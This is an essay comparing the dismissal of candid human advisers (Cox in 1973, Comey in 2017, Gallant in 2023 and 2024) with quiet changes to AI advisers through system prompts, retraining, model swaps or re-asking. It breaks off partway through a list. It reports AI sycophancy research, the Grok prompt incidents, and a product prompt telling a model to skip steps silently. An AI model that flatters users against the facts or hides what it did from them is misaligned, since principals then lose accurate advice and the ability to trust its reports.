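# Dismissing a Candid Human Adviser and Replacing an AI One: What Each Costs and Who Sees It

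## How a dismissal restrains a leader, and how an AI adviser is changed

Leaders can usually remove their advisers. Ministers, generals and prosecutors have lost their posts after saying something a leader did not want to hear, and the removal has sometimes hurt the leader as well, because other people saw it and held it against him. Leaders now take advice from AI systems too. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, an article for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, cites a survey by the software firm SAP in which 74% of senior executives put more confidence in AI for advice than in family and friends. SAP sells AI products, so the figure should be treated with some caution. Somebody can change what an AI system says without dismissing anyone, and this may remove one of the reasons leaders have had for putting up with unwelcome advice.

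On Saturday 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon had Archibald Cox dismissed. Cox was the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices and the attempt to hide who was behind it, and he had insisted on getting Nixon's secret recordings of his own conversations. The White House announced the dismissal at 8:25 that evening, according to the timeline in Plain Blog About Politics (2013). NBC dropped *The Tonight Show* for a special report. In news footage from that Monday, collected by the documentary maker Retro Report, reporters counted more than 50,000 telegrams to Congress, most demanding impeachment.

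In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a line to the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported an xAI engineer's statement that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation and that the company removed the line once users pointed it out. Users could see the line because xAI had left the instructions public and because Grok repeated it when asked for its reasoning. If someone in a minister's office of twenty people deleted a sentence like "say so when the figures contradict the minister's position" from the instructions of the office's private chatbot, quite possibly nobody else would ever find out.

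### What holds a leader back

The principal is the leader, official or executive who receives advice and can remove or change its source. Candour means telling the principal unwelcome things that the adviser has reason to believe are true.

A principal can have several motives for punishing candour. The truth may be dangerous to him, as the recordings were to Nixon, or it may spoil a plan he has already announced. A written warning also takes away the excuse that he did not know. Some of the punishment comes from plain dislike. *Alignment Without Understanding*, a 2025 comparison of human and machine flattery, notes that people readily accept praise that fits a favourable view of themselves and often like the flatterer better for it. An adviser who brings bad news therefore presumably starts at a disadvantage. Principals also remove advisers for good reasons, such as bad work or disloyalty,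 and outsiders often can't tell which kind of removal they are seeing.

Visibility and removal cost can both hold the principal back. Visibility is who learns that he removed or changed an adviser, how soon, and with what record and stated reason. Removal cost is the total harm he suffers as a result, including legal trouble and the loss of support, money, time and expertise. If he expects that harm to outweigh the harm from the unwelcome advice, he has a reason to keep the adviser and put up with the advice. (A later section quantifies this comparison.) The restraint depends on what he expects, so a principal who underestimates the reaction, as Nixon did, goes ahead and suffers the consequences.

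The more visible a dismissal is, the more the leader often loses by it, but either can occur without the other. A prime minister with a large majority can publicly sack an unpopular minister and lose nothing, and his own side may cheer. A company can pay a finance director to leave quietly and sign a confidentiality agreement. It then loses the settlement money and her ten years' knowledge of the accounts, while shareholders are told that she wanted more time with her family.

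Part of what a leader loses by removing an adviser depends on how other people react. Voters, judges and colleagues can react only if they hear of the removal, so secrecy protects the leader from lost support and most legal trouble. A leader who removes a human adviser in complete secrecy still has to pay the settlement, spend months finding a successor and do without the lost expertise. With an AI adviser, these remaining losses can be tiny, because an office that deletes one sentence from the instructions keeps everything else the system can do.

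### Advice that softens, and advice that gets picked

Removing a candid adviser can make later advice more agreeable, partly through deterrence. An adviser, or a colleague who watched the dismissal, softens what she says out of fear. For example, a budget official who saw her predecessor lose the post over a gloomy forecast might round her own forecast up.

The selection effect does not require fear. The principal removes whoever disagrees until he is left with someone who agrees. He doesn't have to change anyone's mind, and everyone involved may have been sincere. The evening of Cox's dismissal is an example, though it concerns an order rather than advice. Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Cox, and Richardson refused and resigned. The deputy attorney general, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Solicitor General Robert Bork then dismissed Cox by letter,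 as the University of Maryland Libraries' *An American Presidency in Crisis* recounts.

Selection is enough to make an AI model flatter its user, whether or not the model can fear anything. *Alignment Without Understanding* distinguishes human flattery, which is deliberate and has a goal, from the machine version, which results from a system's design, its training data and the targets its makers optimise for. The machine version is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it serves at the expense of accuracy. Researchers measure different things under that name. LaMontagne's article separates numerical sycophancy, where the model shifts its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, where the flattery is in the tone. The numerical kind is the main concern for a principal who needs to know whether a bridge will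 hold.

There is some evidence that users themselves select for sycophantic AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophantic answers also raised users' trust in the model. The paper infers that people may be drawn to such models and use them more, but the trust ratings alone don't establish how people behave over time.

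More recent evidence points the other way. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested people on a broad set of decision tasks, fixed in advance, and found that talking to an AI made their choices less polarised on average, and more accurate where a right answer existed. A more sycophantic model still reduced polarisation, but by less. So an agreeable AI adviser can be better than none. The paper says the result might not hold for questions that touch a person's identity or ego, and a head of government asking whether his own policy has failed is asking such a question. The paper also doesn't cover the case that matters most here, in which a leader deliberately changes the adviser until it agrees with him.

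### Four ways to change what an AI adviser says

The AI advisers discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text by calculating with billions of internal numbers called weights. The vendor that makes or supplies a model, the office that deploys it, and the user who types the questions usually all have access to it. The principal may be the user, the head of the deploying office, or both. Few principals own the vendor, though Musk does.

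**Editing the system prompt.** The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the system prompts of 88 commercial products, describes it as developers' main means of turning a general model into a particular product, because it sets the persona, the topics, and whose interests come first. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Singh and Kirsten, 2025) explains that the vendor writes a base prompt and that deployers and outside developers can add their own text without seeing one another's additions, while the end user sees none of it. Where a vendor has released the model's weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek and Meta had by July 2025, whoever hosts the model writes the prompt (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator System Prompt Transparency*, 2025).

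OpenAI trains its models to follow a published rulebook that ranks these layers, placing the company's own rules above the developer's instructions and the developer's above the user's, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). If a minister types "be blunt with me", a developer instruction written by his chief of staff can therefore override his request, and he may not know that the instruction exists.

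Editing an AI adviser's prompt takes minutes and costs almost nothing beyond the time of whoever writes and tests it. One sentence can be enough to change the answers, although prompts have limits. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, Grok still leaned left on some social questions after xAI had rewritten its instructions to push it right. An edit can also be quite specific. One prompt in the collection that Lin and colleagues audited told the model to skip any requested step that made no sense and not tell the user. They found at least one instruction working against the user's interests in roughly 40% of the products. Those were commercial products, not government offices, but the technique is the same.

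Changing an AI adviser's instructions usually leaves little public trace. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and xAI, of the eight companies it reviewed, published their system prompts. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) adds, citing earlier work, that most platforms instruct their models to conceal the prompt. Companies have respectable reasons for secrecy, since a secret prompt is harder to attack and harder for competitors to copy. Even published prompts leave gaps. Anthropic's *System prompts* page has dated entries for the company's own apps, but for current models it gives only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. It does not cover the API that other organisations use to build Claude into their software. In July 2025 the developer Simon Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts appeared nowhere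 in the company's published history of prompts.

Editing even a few lines of a system prompt can lead to legal punishment if the edit becomes known. Lin and colleagues describe a Shanghai court that sentenced two developers to prison for rewriting system prompts so that a companion chatbot would produce prohibited content. The court was not protecting candour in that case.

**Retraining** alters the model's weights. In a common method, the trainer has people or another program score the model's answers to a set of questions, then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. If the scorers like agreement, the model will agree more. Vendors have produced sycophantic models this way without intending to.

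Normally the vendor does the retraining. A deploying office can do it if it holds the weights or if the vendor sells further training as a service, but an ordinary user cannot. Retraining is slower than editing the system prompt. The Decoder (2025) reported that after users complained in July 2025 that Grok 4 was consulting Musk's opinions before answering, xAI rewrote the system prompt within days but said that a fix to the underlying model was still "in the works". The work involved varies widely. Adjusting a small open model on a few thousand examples may take some hours of rented computing, while reworking a flagship model requires engineers, computing capacity and a new round of safety tests, probably over weeks.

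When a company changes an AI adviser, outsiders mostly see only documents. OpenAI issued six dated versions of its rulebook between May 2024 and December 2025, so readers can at least follow what the company intends, though not what its models actually do. The *AI Safety Index* found no detailed specification of this kind for seven of the nine companies it graded, although Meta has promised one. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported in 2025 that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models. Anyone can compare an old prompt with a new one by reading them, but a model's weights are just numbers, so a person with both the old and new weights would have to run tests to learn what had changed.

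**Model replacement.** The vendor can put a new version behind the same service, the office can connect its software to a different model or vendor, and the user can often choose another model from a menu. The switch may only require changing one setting, but getting a new contract and security approval, rewriting prompts, and helping staff adjust to the new model take time and money. In a large bureaucracy, this could take months. Replacement tends to leave more of a record than the other methods because it can be traced through version names and contract dates.

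It may still be hard to infer the motive from the trace. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had planned to replace Grok 3 with Grok 4 before Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Because the replacement came a day after those posts, on 9 July 2025, the dates alone would suggest that it was a response to them. Conversely, a principal who wants a more agreeable model can always say that the new one is faster or cheaper, and this will often be true.

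**Asking again.** Without changing the model, the principal can repeat the question, reword it, or put it to another model until he gets an answer he likes. A model's answers vary between attempts, partly because the software picks its words with some randomness. Any user can ask again in seconds, at almost no cost.

The closest experiment tested hints rather than repeated questions. Brookings, the Washington research institute, describes a test in which researchers asked models hard factual questions with and without a user's suggested answer. Accuracy dropped sharply when most of the suggestions were wrong. I expect this to apply at least partly to repeated questions, because a leader who asks twice has usually revealed by then which answer he hopes to hear.

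When a leader shops around among AI advisers, the only trace is a chat log, which his own office may keep or delete. Shopping around among human advisers is riskier, because each person he consults remembers the question and can mention it to someone else.

### Who is watching, and what to ask of each case

A model that millions of people use has more watchers than one built for a single office. Because so many people ask it similar questions, some will notice that today's answer differs from last month's, and a few will have the skill and motive to publish the comparison. Grok's users did so again in July 2025, when they objected to new instructions about media bias (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). In a single office, the only people who see the answers work for the principal, and they may have no earlier answer to compare.

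The cases that follow, human and AI, all face the same five questions:

1. Who knew about the removal or change? A whole country, a few colleagues and a vendor's engineers are very different audiences.
2. How soon did they know? People who find out months later have a harder time undoing anything.
3. What reason did the principal have to give? Many principals offer a reason of their own accord, so the point is whether a law, a contract or a parliament could demand one.
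4. What did it cost the principal, counting support, legal trouble, money, time and expertise?
5. Did anyone reverse it? Reinstating the adviser counts, and so does restoring the old instructions or appointing a successor who carries on the same work.

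## Two American dismissals: Archibald Cox in 1973 and James Comey in 2017

Archibald Cox and James Comey were each dismissed while running an investigation that reached into the president's circle. They were investigators more than advisers, so the anger at their dismissals may have been about obstructing an inquiry rather than punishing candour. They are still a good place to start because a federal judge examined Cox's dismissal and a special counsel's office examined Comey's, and both left detailed accounts of who did what, on which day, and what reason they gave.

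### The evening of 20 October 1973

Alexander Butterfield, a former White House aide, had revealed in testimony that the recordings existed. Cox subpoenaed some of them, and on 12 October 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the subpoena. On Friday 19 October Nixon offered a compromise in which a senator, John Stennis, would review the tapes and summarise them for the prosecutors. Cox refused that evening.

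The next day Nixon needed someone at the Justice Department to dismiss Cox, because Cox was the attorney general's appointee and did not serve at the president's pleasure, as the federal judge Gerhard Gesell later explained in *Nader v. Bork* (1973). Before his confirmation, Attorney General Richardson had given the Senate detailed commitments about Cox's independence, and he resigned rather than break them. His deputy, Ruckelshaus, had given Congress similar assurances and also refused to dismiss Cox. Bork, who was next in line, had given none. He took the oath as acting attorney general and signed a letter dismissing Cox "effective at once".

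Each refusal made the dismissal more public. If Richardson had complied, the news that evening would have been that the attorney general had removed a prosecutor, for whatever reason he chose to give. Instead the White House had to announce that the country's two most senior law officers had gone as well. It claimed that Nixon had fired Ruckelshaus, but Nixon had written to Bork that Ruckelshaus had resigned, and The Washington Post pointed out the contradiction in its next edition. Bork wrote to Cox that he was acting "as instructed by the President", so Nixon couldn't present the decision as the department's. At a news briefing that night, Cox's staff read out a statement in which he left it to Congress and the American people to decide whether they would still have a government of laws.

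The refusals didn't stop the dismissal, but they made it more damaging to Nixon, because everyone he asked could resign and explain why. Even Bork thought about resigning afterwards, and by his account Richardson and Ruckelshaus persuaded him to stay for the good of the department. In memoirs published after his death, Bork wrote that Nixon had promised him the next seat on the Supreme Court, but Nixon never managed to keep that promise.

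### The regulation that protected Cox

Both promises and a Justice Department regulation protected Cox. Richardson had issued the regulation after negotiations with the Senate Judiciary Committee over its terms, and it allowed the special prosecutor to be removed only for "extraordinary improprieties on his part". Anyone dismissing Cox therefore needed a reason of that kind, and a court could check whether that reason existed.

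Gesell ruled on 14 November, 25 days after the dismissal, that it was illegal. He reasoned that a government department must obey its own regulations while they are in force, a principle the Supreme Court had already applied to the dismissal of officials. Bork's side admitted that Cox had committed no extraordinary impropriety. Cox had lost his job because he insisted that the White House obey a court order.

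Bork also argued that abolishing the office had lawfully removed Cox even if the letter had not. He had rescinded the regulation three days after dismissing Cox and backdated the change to 21 October. Gesell rejected this argument as well. The regulation entitled the special prosecutor to continue until he judged his work complete or agreed an end date with the attorney general, so nobody could abolish the office without his consent. Bork had also restored the office less than three weeks after abolishing it, under an almost identical regulation. Gesell called the manoeuvre "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox.

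The plaintiffs also relied on the commitments Richardson had made to the Senate. Gesell found that these had no legal effect, whatever their moral or political weight. The regulation contained much the same undertaking, but it was binding because Richardson had issued it under powers Congress had given him.

The ruling didn't give Cox his job back. He had not joined the lawsuit, and the N.Z. Press Association's *Cox's dismissal ruled illegal* reported that he had returned to Harvard and did not want the post. The campaigner Ralph Nader and three members of Congress had brought the case. Gesell ruled that Nader lacked standing, the legal stake needed to sue, but let the members of Congress proceed, partly because they were considering impeachment and bills to protect the investigation. Without them, a court might never have ruled on whether the dismissal was legal.

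Nixon did lose some control over the post. Leon Jaworski took over as special prosecutor on 5 November under the new regulation, which added that the president could not have him removed, even for extraordinary improprieties, unless the president determined that specified congressional leaders had reached a consensus in favour. This made Jaworski harder to dismiss than Cox had been, and he carried on the same investigation, including the parts about wider corruption in the White House. The Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on removal, which a later section covers, partly determine how far an American official can still rely on such a rule.

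### What the dismissal cost Nixon, and what he had already lost

The public reacted quickly. Western Union, the telegraph company, reported a record 71,000 telegrams at its Washington office in the first 36 hours. The lower figure in Retro Report's footage, more than 50,000, covered messages to Congress, so both counts may be right. A short opinion telegram to Washington cost $1.25. Senator Barry Goldwater, a conservative Republican, had received 270 telegrams for impeachment and about a dozen against, although his telephone calls were more evenly divided.

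People who send telegrams tend to feel strongly, and a poll showed that the public was more evenly divided. Oliver Quayle's firm, polling for NBC News in the days after the dismissal, found 44% in favour of impeaching Nixon, 43% against and 13% undecided. This was the first time that supporters of impeachment had outnumbered opponents, but their one-point lead was within the sampling error of two to three points.

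Congress did more than the polls suggested it would. The journalist Stanley Cloud later counted at least 22 impeachment resolutions, along with 12 bills and resolutions calling for a new special prosecutor. The House began its impeachment process on 30 October, ten days after the dismissal. The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper at Cox's university, called it the first serious impeachment inquiry in more than a century and attributed it to the firings. Nixon had dismissed Cox to avoid giving up recordings, but he soon released some of the subpoenaed tapes to the court, which the Crimson credited to public pressure.

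Cox's dismissal can explain little of the fall in Nixon's popularity. In the Gallup figures that ABC News' *Public Opinion and Nixon's Downfall* collects, his approval was 67% in January 1973, 57% at the start of April, 48% at the end of that month, 31% by early August and 27% by October. Nixon had therefore lost 36 points before he dismissed Cox, and the dismissal can account for at most four more. His approval then stayed at about 27% for his remaining nine months in office.

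The link to the impeachment inquiry is stronger, although other factors also pushed toward one. Jacobson (2017), in *How similar are the Saturday Night Massacre and the Comey firing?*, a comparison for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, points out that the former White House lawyer John Dean had already testified in public for days that Nixon was leading the cover-up. The opposition party controlled Congress. Nixon had also lost his appeal over the subpoena, so even if he had kept Cox, he would have had to hand over the tapes or openly defy a court. The dismissal probably made the House act sooner and gave its members a simple grievance, but it is much harder to argue that Nixon would have survived without it. When he resigned on 9 August 1974, he was facing almost certain impeachment.

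### Comey and the changing reason

President Donald Trump dismissed James Comey as director of the FBI on 9 May 2017, four years into Comey's ten-year term. Comey was overseeing an investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links with Trump's campaign. He had told Trump privately three times that Trump was not personally under investigation, but he would not say so in public, and he declined again before a Senate committee on 3 May.

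Special counsel Robert Mueller, who took over the investigation, reconstructed what happened next from interviews and aides' notes in a report that the U.S. Department of Justice published in 2019. On Friday 5 May, over dinner at his resort in New Jersey, Trump dictated ideas for a dismissal letter to his adviser Stephen Miller. He told Miller not to tell anyone at the White House because he was worried about leaks. On Monday he read the letter's opening to his senior advisers and told them not to try to talk him out of it. The White House counsel, Don McGahn, and a lawyer on his staff, Uttam Dhillon, urged him to let Comey resign instead. Trump refused, and Dhillon tried again the next day without success.

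A resignation would not have hidden Comey's departure, but it would have let both men give a bland reason and say no more. Trump went against his lawyers' advice and fired him, which was more visible. A president may dismiss an FBI director for any reason or none. The regulation had required Nixon's side to explain itself, but nothing required Trump to, and he could have written a one-line letter.

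Instead he offered reasons, and they changed within two days:

- On the afternoon of Tuesday 9 May the White House announced that Trump had acted on the "clear recommendations" of the attorney general, Jeff Sessions, and his deputy, Rod Rosenstein. Rosenstein's memo criticised Comey's handling of the FBI's investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. Trump had asked for the memo the day before, when he had already decided.
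- That night Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, told reporters that the decision had been entirely Rosenstein's.
- On Wednesday his deputy, Sarah Sanders, added that the FBI's ordinary agents had lost confidence in Comey, and that the White House had heard from "countless" members of the bureau. She later told Mueller's investigators that this had been a slip of the tongue.
- On Thursday Trump told the NBC interviewer Lester Holt that he had been going to dismiss Comey "regardless of recommendation". He said that when he decided to do it he had been thinking that the Russia story was made up.

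Comey's deputy, Andrew McCabe, told the Senate that same Thursday that Comey still had broad support inside the FBI. Comey was visiting the bureau's Los Angeles office when Trump's letter reached its headquarters in Washington, and according to Jacobson he reportedly learned of his dismissal only after the news had broken.

The official reason for Comey's dismissal lasted such a short time partly because Rosenstein would not lie about it. Unlike Richardson in 1973, he did what the president asked and wrote the memo. But when Trump wanted him to include "the Russia stuff", he replied that Russia was not the basis of his recommendation, and he told colleagues that his reasons were not the president's. On the night of the dismissal, the White House wanted to announce that the idea had been Rosenstein's, and he refused to take part in what he called a "false story". Trump then telephoned to ask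 him to hold a press conference, and Rosenstein warned him that he would tell reporters the truth if they asked. Both he and Sessions complained to McGahn the next day.

### Comey's notes and the special counsel

Comey had also kept notes of his conversations with Trump. One memo recorded a one-on-one meeting in the Oval Office on 14 February, at which Trump said he hoped Comey could let go of the investigation into Michael Flynn, who had just lost his post as national security adviser. On 12 May, three days after the dismissal, Trump wrote on Twitter that Comey had "better hope that there are no 'tapes'" of their conversations. Comey then arranged for the memo's contents to reach The New York Times, which reported them on 16 May. He later testified that he had thought this might lead to the appointment of a special counsel.

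Rosenstein, who was in charge of the Russia investigation because Sessions had withdrawn from it, appointed Mueller the next day, eight days after the dismissal. PBS NewsHour (2019) concluded that the dismissal had led directly to the appointment. Comey's disclosure was the more immediate cause, at least by his own account of what he intended, and the dismissal gave him both a motive and the freedom to make it.

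Trump had been angry that Comey would not tell the public that the president was not under investigation. Firing Comey brought an investigation on, and on 14 June The Washington Post reported that Mueller was examining whether Trump had tried to obstruct justice. Mueller's inquiry lasted nearly two years, took up the time of a large part of the White House staff and produced a public record of their private conversations. When Trump heard of Mueller's appointment, he told his advisers that it was the end of his presidency. It wasn't, but his reaction suggests how much damage he expected.

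Mueller did not settle whether the dismissal was a crime. He examined it against the three elements of obstruction of justice:

1. **An obstructive act.** Dismissing Comey would qualify if its natural and probable effect was to impede the investigation, for example by discouraging his successor. Against this, officials below the director run FBI investigations, and Trump had made McCabe interim director although McCabe told him how closely he had worked with Comey.
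2. **A link to a legal proceeding.** Trump would have to have foreseen a prosecution or a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges. No grand jury had begun to hear evidence in the Russia investigation when he dismissed Comey, but there was evidence that he knew Flynn could face prosecution.
3. **Intent.** Mueller found substantial evidence that the catalyst was Comey's refusal to state publicly that Trump was not under investigation. He found much less support for Trump's other stated reasons. Trump had known all about the Clinton emails when he took office, and had still wanted Comey to stay.

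Mueller also found that the evidence did not establish that Trump had dismissed Comey to cover up a conspiracy with Russia. According to the summaries reprinted in Lawfare's *Full Text of the Mueller Report's Executive Summaries*, he considered the dismissal lawful on its face but held that Congress can still forbid a president to use a lawful power for a corrupt purpose. He decided not to make the judgment a prosecutor would normally make, and his report neither accused Trump of a crime nor exonerated him.

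Dismissing Comey led to a long investigation of Trump that ended without a charge against him. No court reinstated Comey, but the investigation continued under Mueller, which partly reversed the dismissal, as Jaworski's appointment had in 1973.

### What the polls recorded

Gallup (2017) interviewed 1,013 adults on 10 and 11 May and found that 46% disapproved of Comey's dismissal and 39% approved. Views split largely by party, with 79% of Republicans approving and 78% of Democrats disapproving. Independents disapproved by 45% to 32%. Trump's overall job approval averaged 41% in the three days after the dismissal, about the same as before. NBC News' *29 Percent of Americans Approve of FBI Director Comey's Firing* (2017) put his job approval at 39%, one point lower than the month before, a change well within the margin of error.

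Comey's dismissal seems to have won Trump some support from his own side. Morning Consult's *Partisanship a Strong Factor in Voters' Stance on Comey Firing* (2017) compared its results with its own mid-April poll, in which 31% of Republican voters thought Trump should get rid of Comey. After the firing, 62% of Republicans thought Trump was right, according to Business Insider's *Trump's base is rallying in support of his controversial decision*, while the share of Democrats in favor fell from 22% to 16%. The two questions differed slightly, and it is easier to back a decision already taken than to call for one. Still, many Republicans apparently based their view of Comey on Trump's decision to fire him.

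Morning Consult found that 74% of voters had heard a lot or some about Comey's dismissal, yet the news barely affected the president's standing.

| Pollster | Polling period | Approved | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 9–11 May 2017 | 35% | 33% |
| Gallup | 10–11 May 2017 | 39% | 46% |
| NBC News | published 14 May 2017 | 29% | 38% |
| YouGov | published 17 May 2017 | 34% | 40% |

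The polls measured only the first reaction. YouGov's *Comey isn't popular, but neither is the decision to fire him* (2017) notes that its interviews ended before the reports that Trump had asked Comey to drop the Flynn investigation, which were the most damaging part of the story. More people viewed Comey unfavourably than favourably, so some of those who approved of the firing may have been glad to see him go. YouGov suggested that people perhaps objected more to how and why Trump had fired Comey than to Comey losing his job.

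Trump was also in a stronger position than Nixon had been. Jacobson's experts pointed out that his own party controlled Congress, voters were more firmly divided by party, and nobody in a position to start an impeachment was calling for one. In both cases the most serious consequences came from institutions that could act without waiting for public opinion to shift. In 1973 these were the court and the House. In 2017 it was mainly the Justice Department, where the deputy attorney general had the power to appoint a special counsel.

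### Was it about candour?

Cox was dismissed after demanding evidence, and Comey after he would not repeat in public the welcome news he had given Trump in private. Neither man lost his job for giving a president unwelcome advice. In the NBC News poll, 46% agreed that Trump had dismissed Comey to slow down the Russia investigation, and 38% thought it was because of the Clinton emails. The poll also found 78% in favour of an independent commission or special prosecutor, as one would expect if people mainly cared about the investigation.

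An earlier dismissal supports that reading. In July 1993 President Bill Clinton removed another FBI director, William Sessions. Gallup found that 44% approved and 24% disapproved, although Clinton's job approval was 41%, the same as Trump's when he dismissed Comey. Unlike Comey, Sessions was not leading an inquiry into the president's campaign, and a Justice Department report had already raised serious questions about his taxes and his use of government property. Gallup thought these different circumstances might be the main explanation for the different reactions, but it also noted that people had become more partisan since 1993. If the public objects to obstruction more than to the punishment of candour, a leader who dismisses an adviser for a gloomy forecast can expect a much milder reaction than Nixon or Trump got.

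In the Comey affair, Trump's advisers in the ordinary sense were his own aides, and several of them were candid. His chief strategist, Steve Bannon, told him before the dismissal that it was too late to fire Comey, and that he could fire the FBI director but not the FBI. After Mueller's appointment, McGahn warned him that "knocking out Mueller" would be used as further evidence of obstruction. Reince Priebus, the chief of staff, told a friend of the president in June that he hoped there would not be another blow-up like the one over Comey.

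The aides plainly had the cost of the first dismissal in mind, but it had less effect on Trump. On 13 June he had his spokeswoman say he had no intention of dismissing Mueller. Four days later, by McGahn's account, he phoned McGahn at home and told him to have Mueller removed. McGahn had grown up in the Reagan years and admired Bork as a judge, and he did not want to become "Saturday Night Massacre Bork". He let Trump think he would make the call, then drove to the office to pack his belongings and resign. Priebus and Bannon persuaded him to stay, and he was back at work on Monday.

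Mueller kept his post because McGahn remembered what had happened to the people who took part in dismissing Cox, and because Trump needed McGahn's help. When the press reported the story in early 2018, Trump pressed McGahn to deny it, and McGahn refused. Trump also asked him why he had told the special counsel about it and why he took notes.

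## Israel's defence minister, dismissed in 2023 and again in 2024

Yoav Gallant was closer to an adviser in the ordinary sense than Cox or Comey. He was Israel's defence minister, a former senior general and a member of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's party, Likud. Netanyahu dismissed him in March 2023, a day after Gallant publicly warned that a government plan was harming the army. He took Gallant back 15 days later. In November 2024 Netanyahu dismissed him again, and Gallant did not return.

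### The warning of March 2023

Netanyahu's government took office at the end of December 2022 with 64 of the 120 seats in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and set out to weaken the courts. *A tactical pause* (2023), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes the central bill. Politicians held four of the nine seats on the committee that appointed judges. The bill would have given them six, and the justice minister would have picked two of the other three members. The government argued that it was reining in an interventionist Supreme Court. Critics thought it was removing the main check on its power. Netanyahu was himself on trial for corruption, which he denied.

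After almost three months of street protests, a growing number of military reservists, including fighter pilots, were threatening to stop reporting for voluntary duty. Gallant first raised this with Netanyahu in private, telling him on Thursday 23 March that the reservists' objections were hurting Israel's deterrence, according to The Media Line's *Israel's Defense Minister Yoav Gallant Calls for Halt in Judicial Reform*. Gallant had planned a public statement for that evening but abruptly cancelled it.

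Two days later, he said on television that the rift in society had reached the army and the security agencies, and he called this "a clear, immediate, and tangible threat to the security of the state". He wanted the government to pause the legislation until after the Independence Day holidays in April, not to abandon it. JNS's *Protesters gathered for the 12th Saturday in a row this weekend* (2023) quotes him as ready to "take a risk and pay a price", so he evidently knew the possible consequences.

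Netanyahu dismissed Gallant on the evening of Sunday 26 March 2023. His office announced the decision in a single sentence, which Al Arabiya English's *Netanyahu labelled a 'dictator' for firing defense minister over overhaul criticism* (2023) reproduces, and gave no reason. The public learned of one from another minister, Galit Distal Atbaryan, who said Netanyahu had told Gallant that he no longer had any faith in him, according to Ben Zion's Associated Press report, *Netanyahu fires Israel's defense minister for urging halt to judicial overhaul* (2023).

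Several other Likud members had hinted that they might follow Gallant, but the party closed ranks that Sunday. One was reportedly Avi Dichter, a former head of the Shin Bet security agency. He announced that he was backing the prime minister, and the press then named him as Gallant's likely successor. This looks like the selection effect, or possibly deterrence, depending on his reasons.

### The strike and the reversal

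That night tens of thousands of people went into the streets and lit bonfires on Tel Aviv's main highway. Police used water cannon, including outside Netanyahu's private home in Jerusalem, and Israel's consul general in New York resigned, according to DW's *Israel* (2023). Crowd estimates vary widely. OSW gives up to 700,000 people nationwide at the height of the protests, while the Associated Press reported tens of thousands on the Sunday night and tens of thousands more outside parliament the next day.

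On Monday the Histadrut, Israel's largest trade union federation, called a general strike. It had stayed out of the protests until then. The Christian Science Monitor's *Strike and mass protests in Israel halt rollout of judicial plan* (2023) reported that the union called on 800,000 members to strike, while DW gave the number as 700,000. The main airport grounded departing flights, universities and large shopping chains closed, and diplomats walked out of missions abroad. Some of the pressure came from Netanyahu's own supporters. Middle East Eye's *Netanyahu delays judicial overhaul after strikes cripple Israel* reported that Likud voters had joined the protests in large numbers for the first time. Likud politicians also ran most of the local authorities that had quietly supported the strike.

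Netanyahu spent Monday consulting his coalition partners and then announced a "timeout for dialogue". The far-right security minister, Itamar Ben-Gvir, accepted the delay in exchange for a promise to bring the bill back when parliament reconvened on 30 April, if there was no compromise by then. The Histadrut called off the strike at once. Two days after Gallant's speech, Netanyahu had agreed to roughly the pause Gallant had asked for, although he insisted that he would still pass a reform.

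OSW argues that the threat of a general strike, rather than the demonstrations, changed Netanyahu's mind. That seems right, since he had carried on through three months of growing crowds. The dismissal apparently brought the union in, so it did more for Gallant's cause than his speech alone had. Manuel Trajtenberg, who headed an Israeli security think tank, said that Netanyahu could dismiss his minister but "cannot dismiss the warnings he heard".

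On 10 April Netanyahu said in a televised speech that Gallant would stay, citing a worsening security crisis. "I decided to put the differences we had behind us," he said, according to Associated Press' *Israel Prime Minister Netanyahu reverses firing of defense minister amid tension* (2023). Kingsley and Yazbek (2023) reported in *Netanyahu Reverses Firing of Israeli Defense Minister*, for The New York Times, that he had never formally confirmed the dismissal. This presumably made it easier to undo, since he didn't have to reappoint Gallant or remove a successor.

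OSW judged at the time that the confrontation had seriously and probably irreversibly damaged Netanyahu's standing. In polls from that period, more than 60% of respondents had a negative opinion of him and his party, though they may have been reacting to the whole judicial plan. But he kept his coalition together, and 19 months later, still prime minister, he dismissed the same man again.

### November 2024

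Netanyahu announced Gallant's second dismissal on the evening of 5 November 2024, while much of the world was watching the American presidential election. Israel had been at war since Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and was also fighting Hezbollah in Lebanon. Michigan Public's *Benjamin Netanyahu fires Defense Minister Yoav Gallant, replaces him with Israel Katz* (2024) notes that Netanyahu had avoided the step until that day.

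Netanyahu explained the 2024 dismissal at much greater length than the 2023 one. In the statement quoted in The Algemeiner's *Israeli PM Netanyahu Fires Defense Minister Gallant* (2024), he said that trust between him and Gallant had broken down over the running of the war. He said that Gallant had said and done things that contradicted government decisions, that his own repeated attempts to settle their differences had failed, and that Israel's enemies had enjoyed and benefited from the quarrel.

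Gallant gave his own account at a news conference that night. ABC News' *Israel's Netanyahu dismisses his defense minister as wars rage* lists the three disagreements he named:

- **Conscription.** Gallant wanted to end the exemption of ultra-Orthodox men from the military draft. Netanyahu's coalition depended on ultra-Orthodox members, and he was preparing to revive a bill that would preserve the exemption.
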